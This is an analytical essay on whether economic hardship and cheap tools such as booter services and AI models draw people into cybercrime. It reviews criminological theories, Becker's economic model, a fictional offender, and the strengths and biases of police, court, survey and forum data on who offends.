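# Economic hardship, easy-to-use tools and who commits cybercrime

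## What counts as cybercrime and what a person needs to commit it

Cybercrime is crime committed against computers or with their help. Examples include knocking a rival offline during a game and taking online payment for concert tickets that do not exist. Official figures missed most cybercrime for years. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people about crimes they have suffered, did not include fraud and computer misuse until 2016. The measured crime rate immediately doubled, according to *Cybercrime*, a criminology handbook chapter by Collier and Hutchings. Surveys like this still miss businesses, government agencies and people who do not know they were victims.

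One common reason to expect more offenders is that people short of work may turn to crime for money. Another is that tools that do the technical work may let people without technical skills commit cybercrime. Either could be true of some kinds of cybercrime but not others.

### Two kinds of cybercrime

*Cybercrime*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, takes its definitions from the UK government's cyber security strategy. People can commit cyber-dependent crimes only with computers, which are both the tool and the target. An example is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Cyber-enabled crimes are older crimes, such as fraud, that offenders commit or expand using computers. Swindlers sold non-existent tickets before the internet, for example, but one online advert can now reach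 thousands of buyers. The two types also fall under different laws. Prosecutors would look to the Computer Misuse Act 1990 for the attack, because the attacker impaired a computer without authority, and to the Fraud Act 2006 for the ticket sale, because the seller lied for gain.

Cyber-enabled and cyber-dependent crimes tend to attract different people. Like older kinds of fraud, ticket fraud takes a plausible story and an account to receive the money, and people commit it for the same reason. The criminologist Marleen Weulen Kranenbarg, in Leukfeldt and Holt's *The Human Factor of Cybercrime* (2020), reports that cyber-enabled offenders overlap heavily with ordinary offenders, while cyber-dependent offenders differ more from them. Almost none of the cyber-dependent offenders in her own comparative study gave money as their motive. They named curiosity, the challenge or feeling good, and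 some who had launched denial-of-service attacks named anger or revenge. Among older crimes, vandalism had the most similar motives. These motives are self-reported, and offenders may prefer to seem curious rather than greedy. Still, lost income is a much more plausible explanation for ticket fraud than for hacking done for fun.

The line between cyber-dependent and cyber-enabled crime is not sharp, and Collier and Hutchings call it questionable. Protesters who block a doorway deny people a service, as a denial-of-service attack does, and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, is a new technique for the old crime of ransom. Weulen Kranenbarg expects cyber-enabled crime to merge with other crime as every offence acquires a digital part. The distinction is still useful for studying who offends, because it separates crimes by what a person needs to commit them. With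 ransomware, both technique and motive have to be considered, because the technical part is cyber-dependent and the motive is usually extortion.

### From motive to offence

To commit any cybercrime, a person needs a motive, contact with people or material that teaches the crime, and the ability to carry it out, which may be their own, bought, or supplied by an AI model. They also have to believe that punishment is unlikely. If the aim is money, they need a way of cashing out, which means turning stolen data, access or cryptocurrency into money they can spend.

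Leon, a fictional 19-year-old, lives with his mother in an English town and plays online games most nights. The warehouse where he works has just cut nearly all his shifts.

Leon has two possible motives. He wants the money he no longer earns, which might lead him to sell fake tickets, and he wants to get even with a player who keeps humiliating him, which might lead him to a denial-of-service attack. Hardship acts directly on the first. Criminologists use the word strain for the pressure on people who cannot reach common goals, such as income or status, by lawful means. Robert Agnew, who gave strain theory its present general form, argued that failures, losses and mistreatment produce anger and frustration, and that crime is one way of relieving them. If so, Leon's lost shifts could add to his grudge as well as his need for cash. Adam Bossler, who reviews the evidence in Leukfeldt and Holt's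 volume, notes that researchers have tested strain online almost entirely on cyberbullying. The few other results conflict. A Korean study that followed young people for five years linked stress to online delinquency, while an American study of undergraduates, whose measure of strain included being fired and having money problems, found no link with music piracy. Piracy is a poor stand-in for fraud, so the American result is weak evidence about fraud.

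Even with a motive, Leon has to come across the crime before he can commit it. He does so through gaming, when another player mentions a website that will knock people offline. Collier and Hutchings describe newcomers picking up basic skills from YouTube videos, seeing services advertised on Instagram and being brought in by friends. Ron Akers's social learning theory holds that people learn crime from those around them, who show them how to do it, supply excuses and reward it with praise or money. Bossler reports that in studies of hacking, associating with other hackers usually matters more than the other parts of the theory. Weulen Kranenbarg found that the link between a person's offending and that of their close friends was much weaker for cyber-dependent crime than for traditional crime, perhaps because people can learn the skills online without a friend's help.

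Hardship may affect contact by leaving Leon with empty evenings. Collier and Hutchings report that trade on one online black market rose at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when forum users were writing about both boredom and economic change, so it is hard to tell which motivated them. Easier tools affect contact less than one might expect. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied discussions on underground forums and concluded that newcomers value the company and shared identity as much as the knowledge, so they think commentators overstate the role of chatbots in teaching people to hack.

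Easier tools most directly affect ability. Leon could not build a denial-of-service attack, but he can rent one from a booter, a website that knocks a chosen target offline for a fee. Subscriptions have started at around five dollars a month. This is crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of the parts of a cybercrime to people who cannot make them. Renting an attack would make Leon a low-skill offender, known in forum slang as a "script kiddie" or "skid". The Crown Prosecution Service states that most cyber criminals have relatively low skills. For the tickets he needs only a convincing advert, which an AI model could write for him.

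Ability is also related to temperament. Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi's theory of low self-control holds that most crimes are easy and bring immediate rewards, so they appeal to impulsive people who think little about consequences. The theory doesn't fit skilled hacking well, because the skill takes patience to acquire. In a study of college students, Bossler and a colleague found that those who learned to hack without help from other hackers needed higher self-control, while students with low self-control tended to learn through other people. If that holds more widely, easier tools could change who offends as well as how many people do, because they remove the need for the long practice that kept impulsive people out.

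Leon's denial-of-service attack doesn't require cashing out, because his reward is his rival's disappearance from the game. The ticket money, however, has to go into an account, and a bank account is in someone's name. Thieves therefore move money through mule accounts, which stand between them and the victim. According to Collier and Hutchings, even people who extort large sums in Bitcoin can struggle to turn it into cash. Hughes and colleagues count cashing out among the dull logistical jobs that keep many criminal businesses small. Better hacking tools don't help with any of this. Hardship might help indirectly, because local gangs draw in young people to cash out the proceeds of fraud. Leon could enter cybercrime that way without having deceived or hacked anyone.

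Finally, Leon must believe he will get away with it. Collier and Hutchings judge that low-level offenders who think they are largely safe from the police have often been right, because forces put rare, costly cases ahead of numerous small ones. Weulen Kranenbarg adds that family and friends may never find out, so shame may not restrain an offender as it would a shoplifter. Easier tools could strengthen Leon's belief, because a website with a price list and a payment page looks like a shop, and he may not think of what he buys there as a crime.

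### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker treated the decision to offend as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In symbols, the person offends if

$$p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y) > U(W)$$

Here *Y* is the gain from the offence, in which Becker included psychological rewards at their money value, *p* is the probability of conviction, and *f* is the punishment, also converted into money. *W* stands for what the person could earn lawfully in the same hours, and *U* is the utility, or satisfaction, that a given sum brings. For someone who is indifferent to risk the condition becomes simple:

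$$Y > pf + W$$

For a person to choose cybercrime, the expected gain must exceed the expected punishment plus the lawful income they give up. People who dislike risk will want a larger gain than this, and people who enjoy it will accept a smaller one.

Suppose Leon thinks he could make £500 in a month from fake tickets, for 40 hours of work. He puts the chance of conviction at 1% and the cost of a conviction at £20,000, so the expected punishment is £200. The warehouse pays £11 an hour.

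| Leon's situation | Gain (*Y*) | Expected punishment (*pf*) | Lawful income forgone (*W*) | Does he offend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He can work as many shifts as he likes | £500 | £200 | £440 | No: 500 is less than 640 |
| He loses his shifts and could earn only £80 from odd jobs | £500 | £200 | £80 | Yes: 500 is more than 280 |
| He keeps his shifts, but a tool cuts the work to 10 hours | £500 | £200 | £110 | Yes: 500 is more than 310 |

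In this invented example, hardship and easier tools both lower *W*. Hardship reduces what Leon can earn in an hour, and the tool reduces the number of hours he has to give up. Hardship also lowers *f* because, as Becker observed, prison generally costs more to people who could earn more outside it. If lost wages made up £8,000 of Leon's £20,000, being unemployed would reduce his expected punishment from £200 to £120.

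Becker thought that this reasoning made special theories of crime unnecessary, including anomie, a forerunner of strain theory, and differential association, from which Akers developed social learning. That conclusion is too hasty for cybercrime because the condition takes *Y* as given. For someone who has never met a fraudster, does not know how the scheme works and has nowhere to send the money, *Y* is close to zero, and no fall in wages will make the crime worthwhile. Much of the disagreement between Becker and the criminologists is about how many people are in that position. Wages and punishments determine who commits the crime if nearly everyone could, but if few could, contact with offenders and ability mostly determine it, and wages matter only for those few.

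### Which barrier holds people back

*Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship. For each crime, it examines the barriers to entry and, separately, what stops the crime from growing once someone has started. This distinction matters for claims about easier tools, because a tool can remove a barrier to entry without removing a later bottleneck. *Plug and Prey* starts from the observation that outsourcing lowers entry barriers for aspiring criminals, then examines which parts of a cybercrime online anonymous markets successfully supply.

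Lack of skill does seem to have been the obstacle to denial-of-service attacks. Collier and Hutchings credit booter services, which sell these attacks, with turning a rare and rather spectacular crime into a high-volume one of at least tens of thousands of attacks a day. The customers wanted an unfair advantage in a game, or something equally petty, and had no proceeds to launder, so little else prevented them once they could buy an attack.

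By contrast, Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from underground forums and found that generative AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Ready-made scripts had already removed much of that barrier, and AI coding assistants gave beginners little more. The latest posts quoted in the study date from the end of 2025, so the finding applies to the tools of that year. It would also largely miss professional groups that avoid open forums.

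An example shows why the two cases can differ so much. Suppose that 1,000 people in Leon's town would steal online if they could, and that 900 of them lack the skill. A tool that supplies the skill adds 900 offenders only if those people lack nothing else. If 850 of them also have no way of cashing out, it adds 50. Lay-offs work the same way. They give a motive to people who had none, but only those who already have everything else the crime requires become offenders. For both claims, the open question is how many people lack just one requirement, and which one they lack.

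## Finding out who commits cybercrime

To estimate how many people lack just one requirement for cybercrime, an analyst first has to know who already meets them all. Nobody has a list of cybercriminals, so researchers build a profile from police files, court cases, surveys, interviews and criminal forums, each of which captures a different part of the population. Leon, the fictional warehouse worker, would appear in some of these sources but not others, depending on what he did and how careless he was.

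| Source | Who tends to appear | Who tends to be missing | When Leon would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police registers and referrals | People whom police traced, or whom a teacher or parent reported | Careful offenders, offenders abroad, anyone whose victim kept quiet | If police seize the booter's customer records and follow up his payment |
| Court cases | People whom prosecutors thought worth charging | Children who got a warning, petty offenders | If enough ticket buyers complain and the bank account is his |
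| Self-report surveys | Young people who agree to answer | Rare, skilled and professional offenders, and people who lie | If he joins a survey panel and owns up |
| Interviews | Caught offenders, former offenders, friends of the researcher's contacts | People with a lot to lose by talking | If police catch him, or a friend vouches for the researcher |
| Forum data | People who post | People who buy a tool and leave, members of private groups | If he writes about what he did |

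To build a profile from these sources, the analyst should first choose which crime it covers, then look for traits that appear in at least two sources with different gaps. The analyst should also check how common each trait is among similar people who do not offend. Choosing the crime can be hard because, according to *Fieldwork experiences researching cybercriminals* (2023), criminal hackers rarely only hack. They may also write malware, attack websites or do technical jobs for a gang.

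### What each source can see

Police registers cover a whole country but contain very few cybercriminals. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course*, a Dutch study that also tracks suspects' employment, includes every adult whom police suspected of a crime between 2000 and 2012, of whom 870 were cybercrime suspects and 1,144,740 were suspected of traditional crime. Yet when Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2025) surveyed 1,240 Dutch people aged 16 to 25 for *Distinct group, distinct traits?*, 3.7% admitted to at least one cyber-dependent offence in their lives. Across a generation, that would come to tens of thousands of people. The two studies cover different ages and years, but that cannot account for a gap this large, so most people who commit these offences never become suspects.

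Those who do become suspects are not a random sample of offenders. *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), by Britain's National Crime Agency, examined a sample of 188 referrals to the agency's cyber unit. Almost everyone the unit had identified had done something that took little skill, such as renting a booter. Schools and local police had found the more skilled offenders, some of whom had broken into their own school's network. The agency's analysts explained that teachers and parents notice a clever child who takes risks, whereas investigators have usually never met the child. The most skilled criminals are probably in neither group. The analysts add that the most sophisticated hacking forums are exclusively in Russian, and British police are rarely able to arrest their members.

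Police programmes also shape the figures. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) covers 1,041 people referred between 2017 and 2025 to a scheme that tries to steer offenders away from cybercrime. Of these, 842 (81%) were under 18. A scheme meant to reach people early will mostly contain young people, so this is weak evidence about the age of offenders in general. After referral, 144 of the 1,041 had a proven offence, but only six had one under the Computer Misuse Act. Perhaps those who reoffended mostly moved on to ordinary crime, or perhaps computer misuse goes undetected more often, which the agency acknowledges is possible.

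Court files and interviews give much more detail about far fewer people. In *Cybercrime trajectories*, the criminologist Alice Hutchings used documents from 54 court cases in four countries and interviews with 15 Australian police officers and seven offenders. She found the offenders through contacts in the IT industry, and five were still active. That is valuable because people who haven't been caught may differ in skill from those in prison. Court files may make hardship look more common among offenders than it is, because sentencing remarks record mitigating circumstances and defence lawyers have good reason to mention a client's debts or lost job. In *Hacker journeys*, Machande, Joinson and Smith (2025) interviewed seven former hackers, who cannot represent those who never stopped.

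Surveys reach people whom police have missed, but the results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count. In *Cyber Offending Among Young People*, Weulen Kranenbarg and Gonzalez-Garcia (2026) surveyed 725 Dutch IT students, who were about 17 on average. Leaving out those who had only guessed a password, 36% admitted to a cyber-dependent offence, almost ten times the share in the survey by Bekkers and colleagues. The students had skills that most young people lack, and the questionnaire included illegally copying files or data, which 22% said they had done.

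Counting password guessing as hacking makes an even bigger difference. In the panel survey, 223 people (18%) had guessed or peeked at someone's password and nine had hacked by technical means, so a profile of hackers that includes both groups will mostly describe password guessers.

An advantage of forum data is that they show offenders talking among themselves. Researchers can also recruit on forums. For *Crime and Calculation*, Botchkovar, Antonaccio and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 active users of the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software. They recruited on English- and Russian-language forums and Telegram, so they could reach some of the people whom British and Dutch police never see. But the respondents were all people willing to answer a stranger's questions, and not everyone on the dark web breaks the law. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022),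 a review of research on cyber-dependent offenders, recommends more objective measures and more work on technically sophisticated attackers. The studies above suggest that research on these attackers is still lacking.

### Why arrests that average 17 may hide older offenders

Much of what people believe about the age of hackers comes from the National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017). Its most quoted figure, given in Out-Law's *Availability of hacking tools encouraging cyber crime, says NCA report*, is an average age of 17 for the suspects and arrested people in the agency's cyber investigations in 2015. The average was 37 in the agency's drugs cases and 39 in its economic crime cases, according to Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* AOL's *Cyber attack suspects' average age down to 17* (2015) puts the average in the cyber cases a year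 earlier at 24. The country's offenders would not have become seven years younger in twelve months, but a change in the unit's cases could easily have lowered the average that much, for example if it began to pursue the customers of one cheap tool. One of the cases involved a 12-year-old who had bought Blackshades, a program for secretly controlling other people's computers.

The agency warned that the report rested on a relatively small number of debriefs. According to BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*, these were interviews with people arrested or cautioned for computer crimes, supplemented with academic studies. The makeup of this sample affects the finding that 61% of hackers start before 16. Someone caught at 17 must have started by then, so a young sample can include almost no people who began at 30.

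Suppose that in one year a national cyber unit arrests 170 teenagers with an average age of 16 and ten adults with an average age of 34. The average age of the 180 people arrested is 17. To estimate the average age of all the country's offenders, we would also need to know how much more likely police are to arrest a teenage offender than an adult one.

| How often police arrest teenage offenders | Adult offenders for every 170 teenage offenders | Adults' share of all offenders | Average age of all offenders |
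|---|---|---|---|
| As often as adults | 10 | 6% | 17 |
| 5 times as often | 50 | 23% | 20 |
| 20 times as often | 200 | 54% | 26 |
| 50 times as often | 500 | 75% | 29 |

We can't tell from the arrest figures which row is right. A factor of 20 is possible because separate differences multiply. To use invented numbers, if adults are a quarter as likely to be identified because they hide better, and police are a fifth as likely to open a case against them because their victims are abroad or never complain, the factor is already 20. A real estimate needs evidence from outside the arrest data, such as a survey that asks offenders of all ages whether police ever contacted them. Arrests are still a good guide to whom the police will meet, which may be all a police planner needs.

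The definition of cybercrime also affects how old offenders appear to be, apart from any bias in who gets caught. Someone who cheats buyers online may be counted in the economic crime figures, where the average suspect was 39, so counting only computer misuse as cybercrime makes cybercriminals look younger.

The same caution applies to the teenage offenders who made headlines in 2025 and 2026. *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime*, a brief from the American think tank New America, describes the arrest in July 2025 of three teenagers and a 20-year-old over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the suspects are guilty, teenagers can do very serious damage, but four arrests cannot show how many do. The brief also puts the average age at arrest in the United States at 19 for cybercrime and 37 for all crime, without specifying the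 years or police forces. Olsson's *Victims and perpetrators of serious cybercrimes 'younger than ever before'* reports that Graeme Biggar, the head of the National Crime Agency, has said children are appearing in the agency's cases at younger and younger ages. His remarks covered child sexual abuse and sexual extortion as well as other cybercrime, so they are a poor guide to the ages of hackers.

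In 2022 the agency's own analysts called it a "realistic possibility" that the average age had fallen since 2017, which on their scale means a 40% to 50% chance. The Dutch surveys cannot settle the question because the IT students answered in 2019 and early 2020, the panel in August 2023, and neither survey tracks a trend up to 2026. It is plausible that more teenagers are offending, but it remains unproven that they account for a growing share of all cybercrime.

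### Two routes into cybercrime

Hutchings used her cases and interviews to describe two routes into cybercrime. People on the general route are under strain, perhaps from debt, a lost job, mental illness or gambling, when an opportunity comes up, often at work. They use computers without advanced skill, and they tend to be older, because strain and opportunities accumulate with age. People on the technical route are mostly young men who start with an interest in computers or games, join online communities, and learn techniques and excuses for offending from other members. On both routes, people carry on because they think detection is unlikely, and they stop when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

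Leon's ticket fraud would fit the general route. His booter attack is harder to place, because he would hear about booters from other players, as a technical offender might, but would need no more technical skill than a ticket fraudster. If tools become easier to use, more offenders will probably combine the two routes in this way.

Two literature reviews broadly support Hutchings's division. Loggen, Moneva and Leukfeldt reviewed 86 documents on cyber-dependent crime published by February 2022. They found a route from an interest in technology and online games, through friends who hack, to offending. Of 27 risk factors, the most significant were being young and male, low self-control, deviant friends and frequent internet use. Loggen, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) reviewed 37 documents on financially motivated crime in *A systematic narrative review of pathways into, desistance from, and risk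 factors* and found two starting points, strain and earlier involvement in traditional crime. Of 33 risk factors, the ones that stood out were being male, unemployment, low self-control, wanting to earn money quickly and deviant friends. They rated 76% of the studies as low or medium quality, and a link with unemployment does not show that losing a job leads people to fraud.

There is least research on the kinds of cybercrime where easier tools matter most. Weulen Kranenbarg and Gonzalez-Garcia point out that most of the 86 documents concern hacking and that almost none systematically explore denial-of-service attacks. Evidence on teenagers' motives is also weak. In *Primary drivers for teenagers’ illegal hacking*, a review in a student journal, Savka (2025) found that five of ten recent studies used the same survey from 2005 to 2007. None of the ten considered money as a motive, so they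 are not evidence that money is unimportant to teenage hackers.

Bekkers and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison of hackers, financial cybercrime offenders and people who do not offend. Their survey included 46 cyber-dependent offenders, 88 financial cybercrime offenders, 244 people who had committed only traditional crimes and 644 non-offenders. The table compares each cybercrime group with the non-offenders, and "no clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

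| Trait | Cyber-dependent offenders | Financial cybercrime offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Higher | No clear difference |
| Job in IT | 24%, against 4% of non-offenders | No clear difference |
| Suspension from school | No clear difference | 3.5 times the odds |
| Manipulative, callous or self-important personality | No clear difference | More pronounced |
| Delinquent friends, and online friends who support cybercrime | More | More |
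| Alcohol and drug problems | More | More |
| Parents' supervision online | No clear difference | Less |
| Social and economic status of neighbourhood | Higher | Higher |
| Age and sex | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The difference in IT jobs is striking, but 24% of 46 people is only 11 people. The 46 is a weighted figure, because the researchers adjusted the sample to match Dutch youth by sex and education, and only 37 actual respondents had committed a cyber-dependent offence. The neighbourhood result does not rule out hardship either, since a young person with no income may live with well-off parents.

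In an interview for the Cyber Security Coalition's *Unmasking the offender*, Bekkers drew a sharper contrast between hackers and online fraudsters. He described hackers as patient and competent, and said they often took an interest in IT before the age of ten. Online fraudsters, he said, are often literally the same people who used to commit crimes offline for money. He gave the example of a suspect whom police arrested first for armed robbery and later for online fraud. The survey supports part of this. Most of its financial offenders had also committed traditional crimes, whereas the National Crime Agency described young cyber offenders in a 2017 report as "unlikely" to commit crimes such as theft, according to The Independent's *Teenagers require ‘very little skill’ to become cybercriminals, report reveals*.

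However, very few of the 88 people in the survey's "financial" group were fraudsters. Five admitted to online fraud and six to phishing, while 52 had committed virtual theft and 30 online identity theft. Bekkers also told the interviewer that fraudsters lack self-control, but the survey did not confirm this. The idea that online fraudsters resemble ordinary offenders therefore rests more on police cases than on the survey.

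The findings on self-control seem to conflict. The review of 86 documents lists low self-control as a risk factor for cyber-dependent crime, but the cyber-dependent offenders in the panel had more self-control than other people. The type of offence may explain this. In Weulen Kranenbarg and Gonzalez-Garcia's student survey, greater IT knowledge was associated with technical hacking, and lower self-control with misusing unauthorised access. CEP, the European probation organisation, describes a similar split in its summary of Weulen Kranenbarg's earlier work, in which cybercriminals who had never been victims had more self-control, while low self-control was common among those who had been both offenders and victims.

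Police referrals include data on autism, which none of the surveys above measured. About 17% of the people police dealt with under the British scheme between 2017 and 2020 had an autism diagnosis or reported autistic traits, while 1% to 2% of the population has a diagnosis. The two figures are not quite comparable because the first includes people who only reported traits, and the agency's analysts did not consider the link conclusive. They also thought that support after a diagnosis might keep many young people out of cybercrime.

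### Gaming, friends and recruiters

National Crime Agency analysts describe a typical first offence in which someone knocks a child offline during a game, and the child finds out how it was done and rents the same service to take revenge. This fits the Dutch survey, in which students who had been victims were more likely to commit every category of cyber-dependent offence. Only eight of the 67 young people in the denial-of-service cases the analysts examined went on to more serious cybercrime.

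Gaming is still a poor way to predict who will offend. In Britain, 72% of children aged 12 to 15 were playing games online by 2019, so most young hackers would be gamers even if gaming had no effect. In the Dutch panel, the non-offenders gamed more than the cyber-dependent offenders did. But the survey asked about current gaming hours and about offences at any time in the past, so someone who learned to hack from other players at 14 and gave up gaming at 18 would count as a hacker who does not game. Gaming probably matters more as a place where people first come across cybercrime than as a cause.

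Leukfeldt et al. interviewed 22 criminal hackers from the Netherlands and the UK, 15 of whom police had caught. Some had met deviant peers through gaming, while others had taught themselves to hack in relative isolation, using YouTube, Google and forums. Bekkers's remark that hackers are not loners is therefore too general.

The evidence on friends is also mixed. Both cybercrime groups in the panel had more delinquent friends than non-offenders did. But *Do cyber-birds flock together?* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and Van Gelder, 2019), which compared 344 Dutch offenders with 1,131 of their social contacts, found a weaker link between friends' offending and a person's own than in traditional crime. The study asked about the most important people in each offender's life, who may not include someone known only by a forum name. People who hack also look for others who do, so the friendships can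 come after the offending.

Recruiters can supply the contact that a beginner lacks. New America's brief, which draws on observations of forums and on conversations with people aged 18 to 30, describes recruitment as gradual. A player asks for help with a game on Discord, a chat service, and someone offers a script in a private message. The player then does simple tasks, is invited to a closed group, and later gets a regular role and praise from the other members. At that stage, getting in depends more on having someone vouch for the newcomer than on technical skill. The brief gives no count of how many people follow this path.

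*Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime* (Bekkers, Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2024) analysed 15 closed Dutch police investigations. The fraud gangs needed professional helpers, recruited helpers and money mules, whose bank accounts the gangs used. Recruiters approached people on Telegram and Snapchat as well as in person. Some recruits were paid as promised, but others were manipulated and possibly threatened. Some people approached the gangs themselves. Bekkers said in an interview that a dozen or fewer core members might use hundreds of mules, and that the core members had usually grown up in the same neighbourhood. They looked for mules in parks and homeless shelters.

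Hutchings, by contrast, found that general offenders mostly act alone. Her cases included employees and sellers on auction sites, while the Dutch researchers had chosen investigations into networks and so were unlikely to find lone fraudsters. Hardship may affect money mules most directly, since a recruiter who goes to a homeless shelter is looking for people who need money.

### What the shortage of women suggests

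Women make up about 40% of gamers in the UK but less than 1% of referrals for cybercrime, according to the agency's 2022 analysis. Hutchings found more women in opportunistic fraud than in technical crime, and many of them had been under substantial strain before they offended. Her evidence about women must come from court files and police officers, because all seven offenders she interviewed were men. In the Dutch panel, sex made no clear difference for either type of cybercrime, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference. Savka's review found disagreement about whether being male predicts teenage hacking.

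Part of the gender gap may come from detection. Teachers and police may be slower to suspect a girl, and forum data may count women as men. One young offender told Hutchings that women in hacking communities faced so much harassment and suspicion that it would probably be easier for them to pretend to be men.

Detection alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 40% to less than 1%, and so is a lack of skill. Renting a booter takes almost no skill, yet booter customers make up much of the caseload, and women are nearly absent from it. The agency's analysts think people usually hear about booters on gaming forums, which can be hostile to women. If that is what keeps women out, easier tools will bring in few of them unless they can find those tools elsewhere.

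## Testing whether economic hardship leads people into cybercrime

People who lose their jobs differ from people who keep them in more than income. Impulsive people, for example, may be more likely both to be fired and to steal, so offenders would often be out of work even if losing a job never led anyone into crime. The ideal test would compare the same person in a year after losing work and a year with work. A Dutch study of police and employment records comes close. Surveys that question people only once provide weaker evidence. Comparisons between countries are weaker still because they rarely observe offenders at all.

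### Comparing people with themselves

For *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course*, Dutch researchers linked police files to population records of each adult suspect's job, education and household for every year. They had about ten years of records for each of the 870 cybercrime suspects, so they could use a fixed-effects model to test whether the same person was more likely to become a suspect in years without a job than in years with one. Childhood and temperament stay much the same from year to year, so they cannot explain why someone offended in one year and not another.

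Suppose, for example, that the researchers follow 190 people, each through one year with a job and one year without, and that each person becomes a suspect in exactly one of the two years. If 90 become suspects in the year with a job and 100 in the year without, the odds ratio for having a job is 90 divided by 100, or 0.9. A ratio below 1 means that people offend less when they have a job. Anyone who works in both years adds nothing to the estimate, because there is no year without a job to compare. The real calculation included several circumstances at once and allowed for the calendar year, since Dutch police became better at finding cybercriminals during the study.

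The table gives the results, with "ns" for those that were not statistically significant.

| Circumstance | Compared with | Odds ratio for cybercrime | Odds ratio for traditional crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job outside IT | No job | 0.90 (ns) | 0.93 |
| Job in IT | No job | 1.14 (ns) | 0.89 |
| Studying a subject other than IT | Not studying | 1.10 (ns) | 0.92 |
| Studying IT | Not studying | 1.06 (ns) | 0.88 |
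| Living with a partner | Living alone | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Living with a partner and children | Living alone | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Living with children but no partner | Living alone | 1.81 | 1.07 |

The first row leaves open whether work affects cybercrime. The estimated effect is slightly stronger for cybercrime than for traditional crime, where it is statistically significant only because the data cover more than a million suspects. The cybercrime estimate is based on 870 suspects, and its published standard error is compatible with anything from a 28% fall in the odds to a 12% rise. An effect as small as the one for traditional crime would have needed roughly nine times as many cybercrime suspects to reach significance.

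The results for IT jobs and education are harder to explain by hardship. People were more likely to become cybercrime suspects in years when they worked in IT or were studying, although each result could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected this pattern because people with a job or a university place gain knowledge and access to computer systems, and criminal groups that need technical help sometimes approach them. Hackers in the survey by Bekkers and colleagues were also unusually likely to work in IT. If the pattern is real, some people commit cybercrime because their job gives them the opportunity, and losing the job would remove that opportunity as well as their income.

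The clearest results concern who people live with. The odds of becoming a cybercrime suspect were 31% lower when people lived with a partner and 46% lower when they lived with a partner and children, a much larger reduction than for traditional crime. The odds were 81% higher when they were single parents. Hardship may be part of the explanation, since a partner often brings a second income and single parents are often short of money. But a partner may also notice when someone spends every night at a computer, and the researchers suggest that people hold back because they have a family to lose. Without income data, the study cannot separate these explanations or show whether becoming poorer makes a person more likely to offend.

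The study may understate the effect of hardship for two more reasons. First, its cybercrimes were mostly break-ins to computer systems, from guessing a password to advanced hacking. The researchers counted online fraud as traditional crime because people can also commit fraud without a computer, so Leon's fake tickets would fall in that category. Having a job does reduce traditional crime, but the category also includes drink-driving and assault. Second, the researchers recorded whether each person was employed on 1 January. Leon would count as employed all year if he lost his job in February and offended in June, or if he kept a contract but lost nearly all his shifts.

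### Asking people about their troubles

Unlike the Dutch registers, a survey can ask people directly about money. In *Cybercrime and Strain Theory*, Parti and Dearden (2024) used answers from 2,121 American adults, of whom 390 admitted to at least one of ten online offences in the past year. The survey covered nine kinds of strain, including money problems, family arguments and unfair treatment. Four were clearly associated with offending after allowing for the others, and money problems were not among them. Crime victims reported 4.4 times as many types of offence as people who had not been victims. The ratio was 3.4 for people who had recently had a bad grade or performance review, 3.3 for people whose parents had divorced and 2.7 for people who had broken up with a partner.

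Money problems were not among the four. If the appendix lists the strains in the order of the questionnaire, money problems had a correlation of only 0.16 with offending, compared with 0.50 for parents' divorce. This seems to be only weak evidence against the hardship explanation, because the ten offences in the survey did not include selling goods that do not exist or tricking someone into a payment. The two most common were excluding someone from an online community and posting hurtful information about someone, which people rarely do for money.

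Some of the answers also look unreliable. Exactly 124 people said they had hacked into a system, 124 said they had distributed malicious software and 124 said they had posted nude photos of someone without permission. It would be a strange coincidence if equal numbers had committed such different crimes, so it is more likely that some respondents answered yes to everything. The researchers removed 139 people who finished in under three minutes, but that would not catch someone who clicked carelessly at a normal speed.

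Careless answers alone could produce the main result. Suppose that 100 people said yes to every question, about both troubles and offences. Few other respondents would report a rare trouble, such as their parents' divorce, so most people reporting it would be careless ones who also reported ten offences. Divorce would then appear strongly associated with crime. Many honest, law-abiding people would report a common trouble, such as money problems, so its association with crime would look weak. The published correlations roughly follow this pattern. That does not prove that careless answers caused them, but it is a reason to give little weight to either the strong associations or the weak one for money.

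The survey questioned each person only once, and Parti and Dearden acknowledge that this design cannot show whether strain caused offending or the reverse. A bad performance review, the closest of the four strains to trouble at work, was associated with offending among both men and women. But someone who spends the night on criminal forums may do badly at work the next day, so the offending could have come before the review.

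### Why comparing countries misleads

If hardship leads people into cybercrime, cybercrime might be expected to rise with unemployment. Al-Suwaidi, Nobanee and Jabeen (2018), in *Estimating Causes of Cyber Crime*, looked for a relationship between the two in ten countries, analysing each separately with data that mostly ran from 2005 to 2017. They found a statistically significant relationship in India, the Netherlands, Spain, Canada and Japan, but not in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Belgium, China or Italy. They published only p-values, which indicate how easily chance could produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. Without the coefficients, readers can't tell whether cybercrime rose or fell with unemployment in the five countries with significant results.

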